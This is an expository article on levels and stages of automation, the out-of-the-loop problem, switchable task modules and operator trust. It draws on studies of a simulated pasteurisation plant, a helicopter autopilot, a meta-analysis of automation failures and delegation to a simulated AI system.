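# Levels of automation and switchable tasks: how operators control how much of a workflow an AI system takes over

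## How automation is divided into levels, stages and tasks

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) collects several definitions. Warren's, from 1956, covered both machines that replace people and machines that control other machines. Billings's widely accepted definition, from 1991, describes a process that controls a task without human intervention. Neither definition specifies how much of a job the machine does. A pilot can fly by hand, let an autopilot hold a heading, or let a computer follow the whole route, and in each case a person is still responsible for the flight. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call that person the operator. An operator may also be a driver, a plant operator, an air traffic controller or a software developer.

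An air traffic controller's work on one flight shows how a job can be divided. When a flight enters the block of airspace the controller looks after, the controller accepts it from the controller of the neighbouring airspace, follows it on radar and checks whether its path will bring it too close to another aircraft. If it will, the controller chooses a new height, heading or speed, radios the instruction to the pilot and listens for the pilot to read it back. As the flight leaves the airspace, the controller tells the pilot which frequency to use for the next controller.

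An engineer could automate all of this at once, so that a machine handles the flight from entry to exit and the controller only watches. Automating by degrees would start with one task, such as keeping two aircraft apart, and gradually increase the machine's role. The machine would first list possible turns and climbs, later recommend a single option, and later still send an instruction unless the controller stops it. Automating task by task would give the machine one complete routine task, such as changing the radio frequency, and leave the controller everything else. A controller might also combine the two approaches by letting the machine change frequencies unsupervised while still approving every turn.

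*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the traditional approach to automation as binary, with each task assigned to either a person or a machine. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

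### The ten-level scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about remotely steered underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Nobody could then build a robot that would do such work alone, so the practical question was how much of it a computer could take over. The table below paraphrases its scale of automation levels, using the later wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column applies the scale to an air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging paths.

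| Level | What the machine does | Two converging aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller works out a solution and gives the instruction |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | The screen lists every turn, climb and speed change that would work |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a descent for one aircraft |
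| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | The instruction goes to the pilot when the controller clicks |
| 6 | Gives the operator limited time to veto, then acts | The instruction goes out after fifteen seconds unless the controller cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The instruction goes out and a notice appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The controller finds the instruction by opening a log |
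| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator | A notice appears only if the software rates the event as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator | The controller has no part in the matter |

The level of automation is how far the machine goes on a given task. From level 2 to level 4, the controller still does everything that affects the aircraft, and only the number of options on the screen changes. At level 5 the machine can act, but not if the controller does nothing. At level 6 it acts unless the controller stops it. If a controller turns away for a minute, the instruction is still unsent at level 5, while at level 6 the aircraft is already descending. The time for stopping an announced action before it takes effect is called the veto window, and its usefulness depends on whether the operator is looking at the screen during that time. Above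 level 6 the machine acts in every case, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns about the action.

The number of levels varies between scales. Gawron also reports a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris: no automation, decision support, a system that acts with the person's consent, a system that acts unless the person vetoes it, and full automation. These correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 of the ten-level scale above. The car industry has a separate scale for driving. An undated article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, applied the ten levels to air traffic controllers' workstations and placed the decision aids being introduced at the time at levels 2 to 5.

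### The four stages

A level describes how far the machine goes, but not with what kind of work. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore added a second dimension, the stage of automation, and distinguished four. PetroWiki, a petroleum engineering reference that has taken over the same division, explains them in terms of what goes on in each:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data. For the controller's flight, radar supplies the position and height.
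- Information analysis draws on working memory and inference. Software projects the flight's path forward and finds that it will pass too close to another.
- Decision and action selection is the choice among alternatives, such as a descent in preference to a turn.
- Action implementation carries out the choice, for instance by sending the instruction to the cockpit.

A system can be automated to a different level at each stage, in which case no single level describes the whole system. For example, an air traffic controller's workstation might be highly automated in gathering information, with radar and software collecting all the positions, and fairly automated in analysis, with a program flagging likely conflicts. Choosing is at level 1 if the controller alone decides what to do about those conflicts. Carrying out the decision is automated again if a data link transmits the chosen instruction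 at a click. An autopilot that holds whatever height the pilot sets does nearly all of the carrying out and none of the choosing.

Parasuraman and colleagues presented the ten levels in the table as levels of decision and action selection, so they apply most directly to the third stage. At the other stages, a level more loosely means the share of the work the machine does. For information gathering, a low level might be a radar that the controller must point, and a high level might be a radar that finds, labels and ranks the traffic by itself.

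The degree of automation combines level and stage, and it rises with a higher level or a later stage. A program that sends instructions unless an operator vetoes them therefore has a higher degree than one that only flags conflicts. The definition does not rank two systems when one has a higher level at an early stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. Experiments have to establish whether failures get worse as the degree rises.

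The stages also affect one another. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* gives the example of a designer who assigns a high level of automation to carrying out actions, which creates a supervision task that would not arise at a lower level. Parasuraman and colleagues make the broader point that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. When a machine sends the controller's instructions, the controller no longer speaks them but has to check that the right ones went out.

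### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to people in that supervising job. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She based her argument on earlier studies and industrial practice, and reported no new experiment.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but can remove only the work that he or she knows how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which nobody has chosen to suit a human being. This usually means watching the machine for faults and taking over when one occurs. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the growing number of jobs that gave people "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

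Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to correct and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a novice. Such an operator also struggles to interpret the instruments, because a strange reading could come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

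Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve best what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching without practice gives them little of this understanding. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

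Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up mainly predictions and half-made decisions rather than a list of readings. This is usually called situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who must take over in seconds has had no time to build it and acts on minimal information.

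Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for an operator to monitor an automated system effectively. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer has taken over decisions because it makes them faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check them in real time and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for each small deviation until it no longer can.

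This loss of awareness and skill, called the out-of-the-loop problem, makes it hard to take over work that a machine has been doing. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, add that automation removes cues that nobody had listed as part of the job. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had used to judge the process. Lee and Seppelt also describe "clumsy automation", which makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder. A flight management system, the computer that steers an aircraft along its route, reduces pilots' work in level flight, when they have little to do, but needs programming as they prepare to land, when they already have a lot to do.

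Bainbridge's remedies depend on whether a process can be stopped and how quickly a failure develops. A plant that can stop cheaply should do so automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and if a failure runs its course within seconds, a person has no time to respond, so the response must be automatic and reliable. For somewhat slower failures, manual responses practised until they are habitual can give the operator time to think. To maintain operators' skills, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

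### Modules, modes and the hand on the switch

For operators to have a period of hands-on control in every shift, the machine must be able to hand work back and later resume it. With some machines, the operator can only take back all of the work or none of it. Others divide the workflow into task modules, which the operator can give to the machine or take back individually. A stage is a kind of work, so one module may contain all four stages. For example, to change a flight's radio frequency, a machine has to detect that the aircraft is nearing the sector boundary, identify the next controller, choose when to send the message, and send it.

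The condition about the rest of the work is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Suppose a workstation has one button for resolving conflicts and another for sending instructions, and switching off the first also switches off the second without telling the operator. Conflict resolution is then not a fully separate module, even though the screen shows it as one.

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input. With caps lock on, for example, the same key types a capital letter instead of a lowercase one. On the controller's workstation, clicking a suggested descent might store the suggestion in one mode and transmit it to the aircraft in another. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another. A controller could then send an aircraft a descent instruction that they meant only to store.

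The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and Seppelt recount, fits this definition. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system began estimating the position from speed and heading alone, though no one on the bridge had touched a switch. The electronic chart looked the same as usual and showed the ship on course. The crew followed it for more than 24 hours while the ship drifted many miles off the route. They overlooked lights on the shore, signs from boats in the area and a change in the colour of the water, and discovered the failure when the ship ran aground.

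Who can change the automation is therefore as important as what they can change. With adaptable automation, the operator changes the level or the tasks during the work. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators used automation this way against management's wishes, and managers had to be present on the night shift to stop them from switching the process to manual. With adaptive automation, the system makes these changes in response to the situation or the operator's state. Kaber and Endsley (2004) describe it as a way to manage workload by moving control between human and machine over time. Bainbridge cites an early rule of this kind from Chu and Rouse, in which the computer took over decisions when one other item was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control.

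Under either arrangement, the machine will at some point return a task to the operator. Either can initiate this return, called a handback, and it is when the losses that Bainbridge described become visible. A controller who has always transferred flights by hand but has left conflicts to the machine for a year has kept the first skill and let the second decay. With separate modules, an operator can therefore develop the out-of-the-loop problem in one task while remaining fully competent at another.

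### How many configurations an operator faces

A configuration is one setting of all the switches, and it determines which tasks the machine handles and at what level. Suppose the controller's workstation has five modules: accepting flights, warning of conflicts, choosing a solution, sending instructions and changing radio frequencies. If each module is either on or off, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, configurations. If each has three settings, such as off, ask first and act alone, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. A single control with three overall modes has only three configurations. Gawron notes that some people in aviation count three such modes for an aircraft: hand flying, autopilot with guidance that the crew sets for short periods, and autopilot with guidance from the flight management computer for hours.

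The number of configurations affects how long training takes. If an operator needed an hour in a simulator for each one, training would take a morning for the three-mode control, most of a working week for the 32 configurations and about six weeks for the 243. The number of possible handbacks multiplies in the same way. With five on/off modules, any one can return its task to the operator while the other four are in any of 16 combinations, which gives 80 different situations in which a single task is handed back.

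For testing, the pairs of modules matter as well as the total number of configurations. Five modules form ten pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2), and each pair might interact, meaning that the two together do something that neither does alone. For example, one module chooses a solution and another sends instructions to the aircraft. If only one of them is on, the controller either tells the pilot what the machine chose or makes the choice that the machine transmits. If both are on, the computer's choice reaches the aircraft without going through a person. A tester can cover every on/off combination of every pair with six of the 32 configurations. One has everything off, and the other five come from arranging the modules in a ring and turning on each set of three neighbours with the other two off. These six tests may still miss faults that depend on a particular setting of three or more modules.

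Prediction during the work is harder, because the operator has to remember the current configuration. Bainbridge, citing Enstrom and Rouse, writes that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what. People also need time to shift from watching to controlling when the configuration changes, even if they make the change themselves.

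Still, the number of configurations overstates how much an operator has to learn. A house with ten light switches has 1,024 configurations, but guests need no training because each switch does the same thing regardless of the others. The workstation's 32 configurations consist of one with every module off, five with one module on, ten with two, ten with three, five with four and one with all five. Each combination of modules could have an effect beyond those of its individual modules. If the modules are independent, no combination does, and the operator has six things to learn: the starting state and what each module does. If one pair interacts, there are seven. With three settings per module, independence reduces the number from 243 to eleven.

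Independence between modules therefore helps the operator more than having few switches, but it is hard to achieve. Two modules may steer the same aircraft, or one may use the other's output. Even modules with no technical connection can compete for the operator's attention, since each one that is on needs some monitoring. The three-mode control avoids most of these problems, but it is coarser, so an operator who wants to take back one task has to take back several.

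These counts assume that the operator can see every switch. With one hidden on/off state, 32 configurations become 64, but the panel still shows 32, so each setting can produce two different behaviours. The electronic chart of the Royal Majesty had one such state.

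## A simulated pasteurisation plant with separately switchable controls

In the early 1990s John Lee, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, and his supervisor Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Three of its controls had automatic controllers, and the operator chose when to use them. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the plant, which processed orange juice. Its operators could adjust the feedstock pump rate, the steam pump rate and the heater setting. They had to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it.

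Three on/off switches give eight configurations, few enough to learn in a morning. But the tasks are not independent in the sense used in the previous section. If an operator speeds up the feedstock pump by hand, there is less time to heat each litre, so whoever controls the heater has to adjust it. The simulation also had time lags and feedback loops, so the effects of a bad setting could take a while to appear.

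Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with the plant. He introduced faults, asked operators to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and recorded which tasks they gave to the controllers. Trust here means an attitude that people can rate on a scale. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, drew on many later studies to argue that this attitude affects how much people rely on a machine.

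### Trust, self-confidence and the current setting

Lee's first experiment tracked trust during temporary and persistent faults. Both kinds of fault affected trust over several trials. Trust fell gradually after a fault and took time to recover once the fault had gone.

The second experiment added self-confidence, which turned out to matter as much to the argument as trust. An operator who thinks the heater's controller is mediocre may still leave it on if they think they would do worse. One who thinks it is good may switch it off if they think they are better. The choice followed the difference between the two ratings, but it also depended on what the operator had been doing before and on a personal leaning towards automatic or manual control. In simplified form, the model is:

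*use now = a × previous use + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + unexplained remainder*

Use is the share of time the controller is on, and *a* and *b* are weights the researcher estimates from the data. The first term represents the tendency to keep the current setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.4, the bias is zero, and an operator has settled into using the controller 80% of the time. A fault then cuts the gap between trust and self-confidence from 0.8 to 0.2. Use falls to 56% in the next trial, then to 42% and 33%, and gradually approaches 20%. A prediction based only on the current gap would put use at 20% immediately, which would be too low for several trials.

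Lee's full model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers, which is a lot for a model of human choice. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults. It also showed that the operators' personal biases, which had only been inferred from behaviour in the second experiment, matched their general attitudes towards automation.

Lee fitted the model to behaviour he had already recorded, so the percentages measure how well it describes operators, not how well it would predict a new one. The ratings also don't show whether low trust led operators to switch a controller off, because someone who has just switched one off may report less trust in it partly for that reason.

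In a later experiment, 24 people each ran the plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Gao and Lee found that, within a trial, the operators mostly spent either all of their time in automatic control or none of it. The formula above allows any share in between, so Gao and Lee built a model with a threshold. In their simulation, an operator using automatic control changes to manual only when trust has fallen a certain amount below self-confidence, and changes back only when trust has risen the same amount above it.

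Gao and Lee set the threshold at 0.27, with ability on a scale from 0 to 1. Two operators whose trust equals their self-confidence can therefore be using different modes, because one was already in automatic control and the other in manual. The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the experiment's four conditions. When Gao and Lee removed the threshold and changed nothing else, the fit in the condition they examined dropped to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching between modes. A threshold of 0.7 did no better (4%), because the simulated operators then never switched. Gao and Lee chose the values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these results support the idea of a threshold more than the specific value of 0.27.

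In half the conditions, operators heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, and in the other half they heard unrelated noise. With the meaningful sound, their trust tracked the faults more closely and their tendency to keep the current setting was weaker, so they changed over with less delay.

Being slow to switch between manual and automatic control can do serious damage. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. When a fault disabled automatic control, operators took over by hand. When a disturbance spoiled their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the others carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as giving a manual command,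 so Lee and Moray ruled out effort as the explanation. They concluded that operators are biased towards persisting with manual control.

The bias towards manual control may not be general. Gao and Lee report that operators in this kind of task tended to favour automatic control. But every trial in their experiment began with the automation on, so a habit of leaving settings alone would also have favoured automatic control. The distinction matters to designers because training might correct a preference for manual control, but if operators mostly keep the setting they find, the starting configuration determines much of what happens later.

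### When leaving an aid off is the better choice

Keystrokes could not explain the behaviour in the pasteurisation plant, but the effort of engaging a machine may explain much of the behaviour in other settings. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) began with an autopilot that nobody used as its designers had planned. Kirlik published the argument as a journal article two years later.

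In the experiment, a person flew a simulated scout helicopter over a partly forested landscape for 30 minutes, looking for cargo and enemy craft, while also typing commands for four friendly helicopters. The scout could fly by joystick or by autopilot. The autopilot's top speed was 75% of the manual maximum, and it burned more fuel, but it kept the scout moving while the person typed. A hand-flown scout coasted to a stop when the pilot looked away. The experimenters therefore expected people to switch on the autopilot before typing and take back the joystick afterwards.

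None of the five people who flew alone did this. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, and one almost never used it. The other two used both autopilot and manual control, but were no more likely to be on autopilot while typing than at other times.

This may be because programming a destination and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted 5 to 15, so a pilot could spend longer setting up the autopilot than using it. Some of the typing was also urgent, and delaying it raised the chance of losing a friendly helicopter for the rest of the mission.

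Kirlik turned this into a decision model. It has four states, one for each combination of manual or automatic flight with typing required or not. In each state the pilot picks a flight mode, and the model gives the average time until the next state and the reward earned meanwhile. The autopilot earns 1 unit per second. The pilot earns *M* units per second by hand, and nothing while typing without the autopilot or while setting it up. Typing sessions last 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them, and disengaging the autopilot takes 1 second. If *T* is the time it takes to engage the autopilot and *P* is the penalty for each second that typing has to wait, the average earnings per second work out as follows:

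| Strategy | Earnings per second |
|---|---|
| Always autopilot | 1 |
| Always by hand | 40*M* ÷ 50 |
| By hand, with autopilot for typing | (40*M* + 10 − *P* × *T*) ÷ (51 + *T*) |

If a pilot is 40% better than the autopilot (*M* = 1.4) and typing can wait without penalty, flying by hand throughout scores 1.12. Switching back and forth, as the designers planned, scores 1.27 if the autopilot engages in one second, which makes it clearly the best option. If engagement takes eight seconds, roughly the time in the experiment, switching scores just under 1.12, so the pilot gains nothing by using the autopilot. If each second of delay subtracts twice the autopilot's score per second, switching is worthwhile only when engagement takes less than about three seconds. If each second subtracts five times that score, the limit is about one and a half seconds.

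For a pilot less than 25% better than the autopilot, always leaving it on works better than always flying by hand. The people who always used it and the person who never did could both have been right, if their skill with a joystick differed. Kirlik could not measure the penalty precisely, and he offered the model as an account of what well-adapted operators would do, not of how these five formed their habits. The model does show that the number of people who leave an aid off is poor evidence about their judgment. He also cites Berg and Sheridan, who found in 1985 that people in an aircraft simulation were reluctant to use an autopilot because the time and effort of engaging it outweighed the benefit.

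Supervision adds to the operator's work for as long as the machine does the task. In an invented example, a plant operator wants to hand a pump over to the machine in order to deal with something else. Controlling the pump by hand takes all of the operator's attention. Setting up the handover takes 40 seconds, checking on the machine takes 15 seconds of every minute, and taking the pump back takes 20 seconds.

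| Length of the handover | Attention needed by hand | Attention needed with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 600 seconds | 210 seconds |

Handing over the pump saves operators attention only if they hand it over for more than 80 seconds. Handing it over for one minute takes more attention than it frees, while handing it over for ten saves six and a half minutes. To choose well, operators have to estimate how long the other job will last, and they often won't know.

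The same automation saves less time for a wary operator, because checking it takes time. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. If the operator in the example checks the pump for 45 seconds in every minute instead of 15, the break-even point moves from 80 seconds to four minutes. At 55 seconds it is twelve minutes, so even the ten-minute handover loses time.

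### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, and named the ways this choice can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They added abuse, in which designers and managers automate tasks without due regard for the effect on people, leaving the operator with the leftover work that Bainbridge described.

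The crew of the Royal Majesty fit the definition of misuse because they relied too long on their electronic chart, while Lee and Moray's operators, who kept manual control until the plant failed, are a case of disuse. When each control has its own switch, an operator can do both at once, for instance by leaving a faulty heater controller on while manually running a pump that the machine would run better.

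Kirlik's pilots show how hard the terms are to apply. "Too little" implies a right amount, which depends on how well the machine and the person would each have done, how long the task lasted, and how much time and effort switching took. An investigator who sees only that an aid was off when something went wrong doesn't have this information.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and that an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of checks without a fault. Over 10,000 checks it will sound about 101 times, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably also ignore the one that is real. Making the alarm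 less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more faults.

Some errors in choosing between automatic and manual control occur before operators weigh the drawbacks of each. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes that operators may not realise they have a choice, or may misjudge how useful one of the options would be.

Disuse can also perpetuate itself. Gao and Lee distinguish machines whose performance an operator can observe at any time from those whose performance shows only when they are on. An air traffic controller can watch how well a radar is working without acting on what it displays, but has to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to see whether it works. If an operator turns off the second kind of machine after a fault and an engineer then repairs it, the operator gets no evidence of the repair. Misuse is less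 likely to persist this way, because the operator can see a machine fail while it is on. If an automatic controller displayed what it would have done while it was switched off, the operator could relearn to trust it without handing over the task.

In any system with several switches, it matters whether distrust of one task module spreads to the others. Muir and Moray ran two experiments with a similar simulated process in 1996 and also found that operators used automation where they trusted it and did the work by hand where they did not. Distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to a separate component in the same system.

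### Delegating single tasks to an AI system

An AI assistant that can edit text, plan a trip and answer questions is one machine with many functions, so Muir and Moray's result suggests that trust in it on one task would affect trust in it on the others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* with 240 adults in the United States. Each participant did ten items in each of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a one-day itinerary and answering questions about pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

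The AI was a simulation with scripted answers. It was right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% in picture questions, and the order of the tasks varied between participants, so its accuracy in one task was no useful guide to its accuracy in the next. Participants still carried their opinion of it from task to task. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If the pattern holds over a wide range, someone who finishes the picture questions believing the AI is 90% accurate will rate it about 20 points higher at the start of travel planning than someone who finishes the grammar task believing it is 30% accurate.

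Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset between tasks as the rational standard, which is debatable. A person who finds that a system is bad at grammar has some reason to doubt its other abilities, and participants could not know that the experimenters had set the three accuracies separately. The carry-over may be a sensible habit that misled people here, and it would also mislead them in practice wherever an assistant's abilities are this uneven.

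Within a task, participants' opinions moved in the right direction but more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. The rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, which depends on how firmly the belief is held. The researchers worked out this firmness by asking each participant beforehand how one correct or one incorrect answer would change their belief. Participants then moved about half as far as the rule required. For example, suppose someone begins with a belief of 70%, held as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers, seven of them correct. One wrong answer should lower it to seven out of eleven, or about 64%, but this person would drop by about three points instead of six. Lee saw a similarly slow decline of trust after faults in the pasteurisation plant.

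The choice to delegate depended mainly on how accurate participants believed the AI to be, and less on their confidence in themselves. This differs from Lee's model, which gives the two ratings equal and opposite weight. The size of the difference is unclear because the newer paper is inconsistent. According to its abstract, self-confidence still reduced delegation when beliefs about the AI were held constant, but according to its introduction, self-confidence did not predict delegation after controlling for those beliefs.

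The set-up also removed two things that mattered in the older experiments. Participants made a new choice for every item, so no setting stayed on by default, and choosing the AI took no more effort than choosing to answer. Each choice was closer to a developer accepting or rejecting a single code suggestion than to an operator handing over a pump for an hour. Participants also learned the correct answer immediately after each item, whereas someone who lets an AI assistant plan a real trip may not discover a mistake until it is too late to correct.

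Without that feedback, trust may have little to do with the quality of the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured how comfortable people were with delegating to an AI before they used one for a longer piece of work. Those who were more comfortable finished with much more confidence in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but comfort had no significant correlation with how complete or valid the result was. One sceptical novice produced a notebook that was 63% complete and rated their confidence at 1 out of 5. Judging by the reported significance levels, the study had only about twenty participants, so although it detected the strong link with confidence, it could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality.

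## Whether more automation makes failures worse

The operators of the pasteurisation plant chose when to use each controller, but in other experiments the researchers set how much the machine did, let people work with it for a while, and compared how well they coped when it failed. Many of these researchers expected more automation to improve ordinary work but make rare failures worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. If the effect is real, designers face this trade-off whenever they add a task module or raise a level of automation.

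### Which function the machine takes

Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a control job into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, they assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both, in various combinations. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task under different combinations, and the automation failed several times.

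While the computer was working, participants performed best when it implemented the decisions. When it failed, participants who had not been implementing decisions themselves recovered worse. This is called the lumberjack pattern, and in this experiment it came from automating one function, implementation.

Automating the selection of options, by contrast, reduced participants' workload and improved their situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. Bainbridge's argument suggests that awareness would fall when a machine takes over the choice. Participants may have had more time to watch the situation because they no longer had to compare options, but the result does not establish this.

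Endsley and Kaber also found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Designers often share a function to keep the operator involved, but here sharing may have required people to read the computer's options as well as think of their own. A switch that hands over the whole function would avoid this problem.

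### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey statistically combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for technical reports. They included only studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on a relevant measure.

The experiments covered different kinds of work and had no common unit of performance, so Onnasch and colleagues converted the results into rankings. Within each study, they ranked manual work 0 and gave each higher degree of automation the next number. This was always possible because no study compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a late stage. They also ranked the outcomes, giving two conditions the same rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

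They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. It compares conditions two at a time. A pair supports a rising trend if the condition with more automation has the higher outcome, and contradicts it if that condition has the lower outcome. Suppose a study has three degrees of automation, and performance is significantly better at the highest than at the other two, which are tied. Two of the three pairs support the trend and none contradicts it, so tau is 0.82 after adjusting for the tie.

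| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | Results of individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 rose with the degree of automation, 1 fell, 3 showed no trend |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 fell; most of the others showed no trend |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 6 fell, 2 rose, 4 showed no trend |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 fell, 2 rose, 4 showed no trend |

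The benefit in routine work is the clearest result. The loss of performance after a breakdown is also statistically significant, but it comes from only nine studies. The result for awareness barely passes the usual threshold for significance, and the result for workload just misses it. Because the method uses ranks, the averages don't measure the size of the harm. A recovery that takes ten seconds longer counts the same as one that takes ten minutes longer, provided both differences are significant.

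For Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the correlation (tau) between degree of automation and recovery was 0.025, or practically zero, although they had reported that removing people from implementation harmed recovery. Both findings can be true because tau measures whether recovery steadily rises or falls as automation increases. The harm from automating one function need not grow with the total amount of automation, so a designer who looked only at the degree would have missed it.

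Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the trade-off gets worse. They proposed the step from analysing information to choosing actions, as when a machine that warns of conflicts starts to recommend solutions too. In the six studies that compared automation on both sides of this step, the average correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

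One explanation draws on the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. An air traffic controller who chooses between a descent and a turn must think about where the other aircraft are. A controller who accepts a recommendation can skip that step, and so knows less about the traffic when the recommendations stop.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. They and their colleagues also found the boundary by searching the data after the main analysis, so new experiments would have to confirm it. Endsley and Kaber's results do not fit the boundary well. In their experiment, recovery suffered when the machine carried out the actions, and awareness was better when the machine chose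 them.

Based on the analysis, Onnasch and colleagues recommended that operators stay partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery is a serious concern. They rejected the simpler advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, more automation can be the better choice if failures are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher level of automation saves an operator two minutes in every hour of normal work but adds 100 minutes to the recovery from each failure. It saves time overall if failures are more than 50 hours apart. If a failure could kill people, time saved is the wrong measure, and even very rare failures may be unacceptable.

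### Leaving the last action to the pilot

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested 12 pilots, who averaged 1,183 flying hours, and varied the automation of only one of their three tasks.

The pilots steered a flight simulator along a path drawn on the display. They also watched five lights and four gauges, and pressed a key whenever one showed an abnormal reading, which happened about twice a minute. The third task was to find targets on the ground. About once a minute a cube, sphere or pyramid appeared, and the pilot had to identify it and fire the matching weapon.

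Each pilot flew three four-minute trials entirely by hand and, between them, two six-minute trials with automated targeting. In the partly automated trial, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. In the fully automated trial, the computer also fired. The pilots always steered and watched the gauges themselves. At the last target of each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon.

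According to Hancock, the pilots steered most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately by hand. This result should be read with some caution, because the printed average error is lower for manual flight than for automated flight. The pilots responded to the gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds) than with full automation (3.81 seconds), but neither time differed significantly from that for manual flight.

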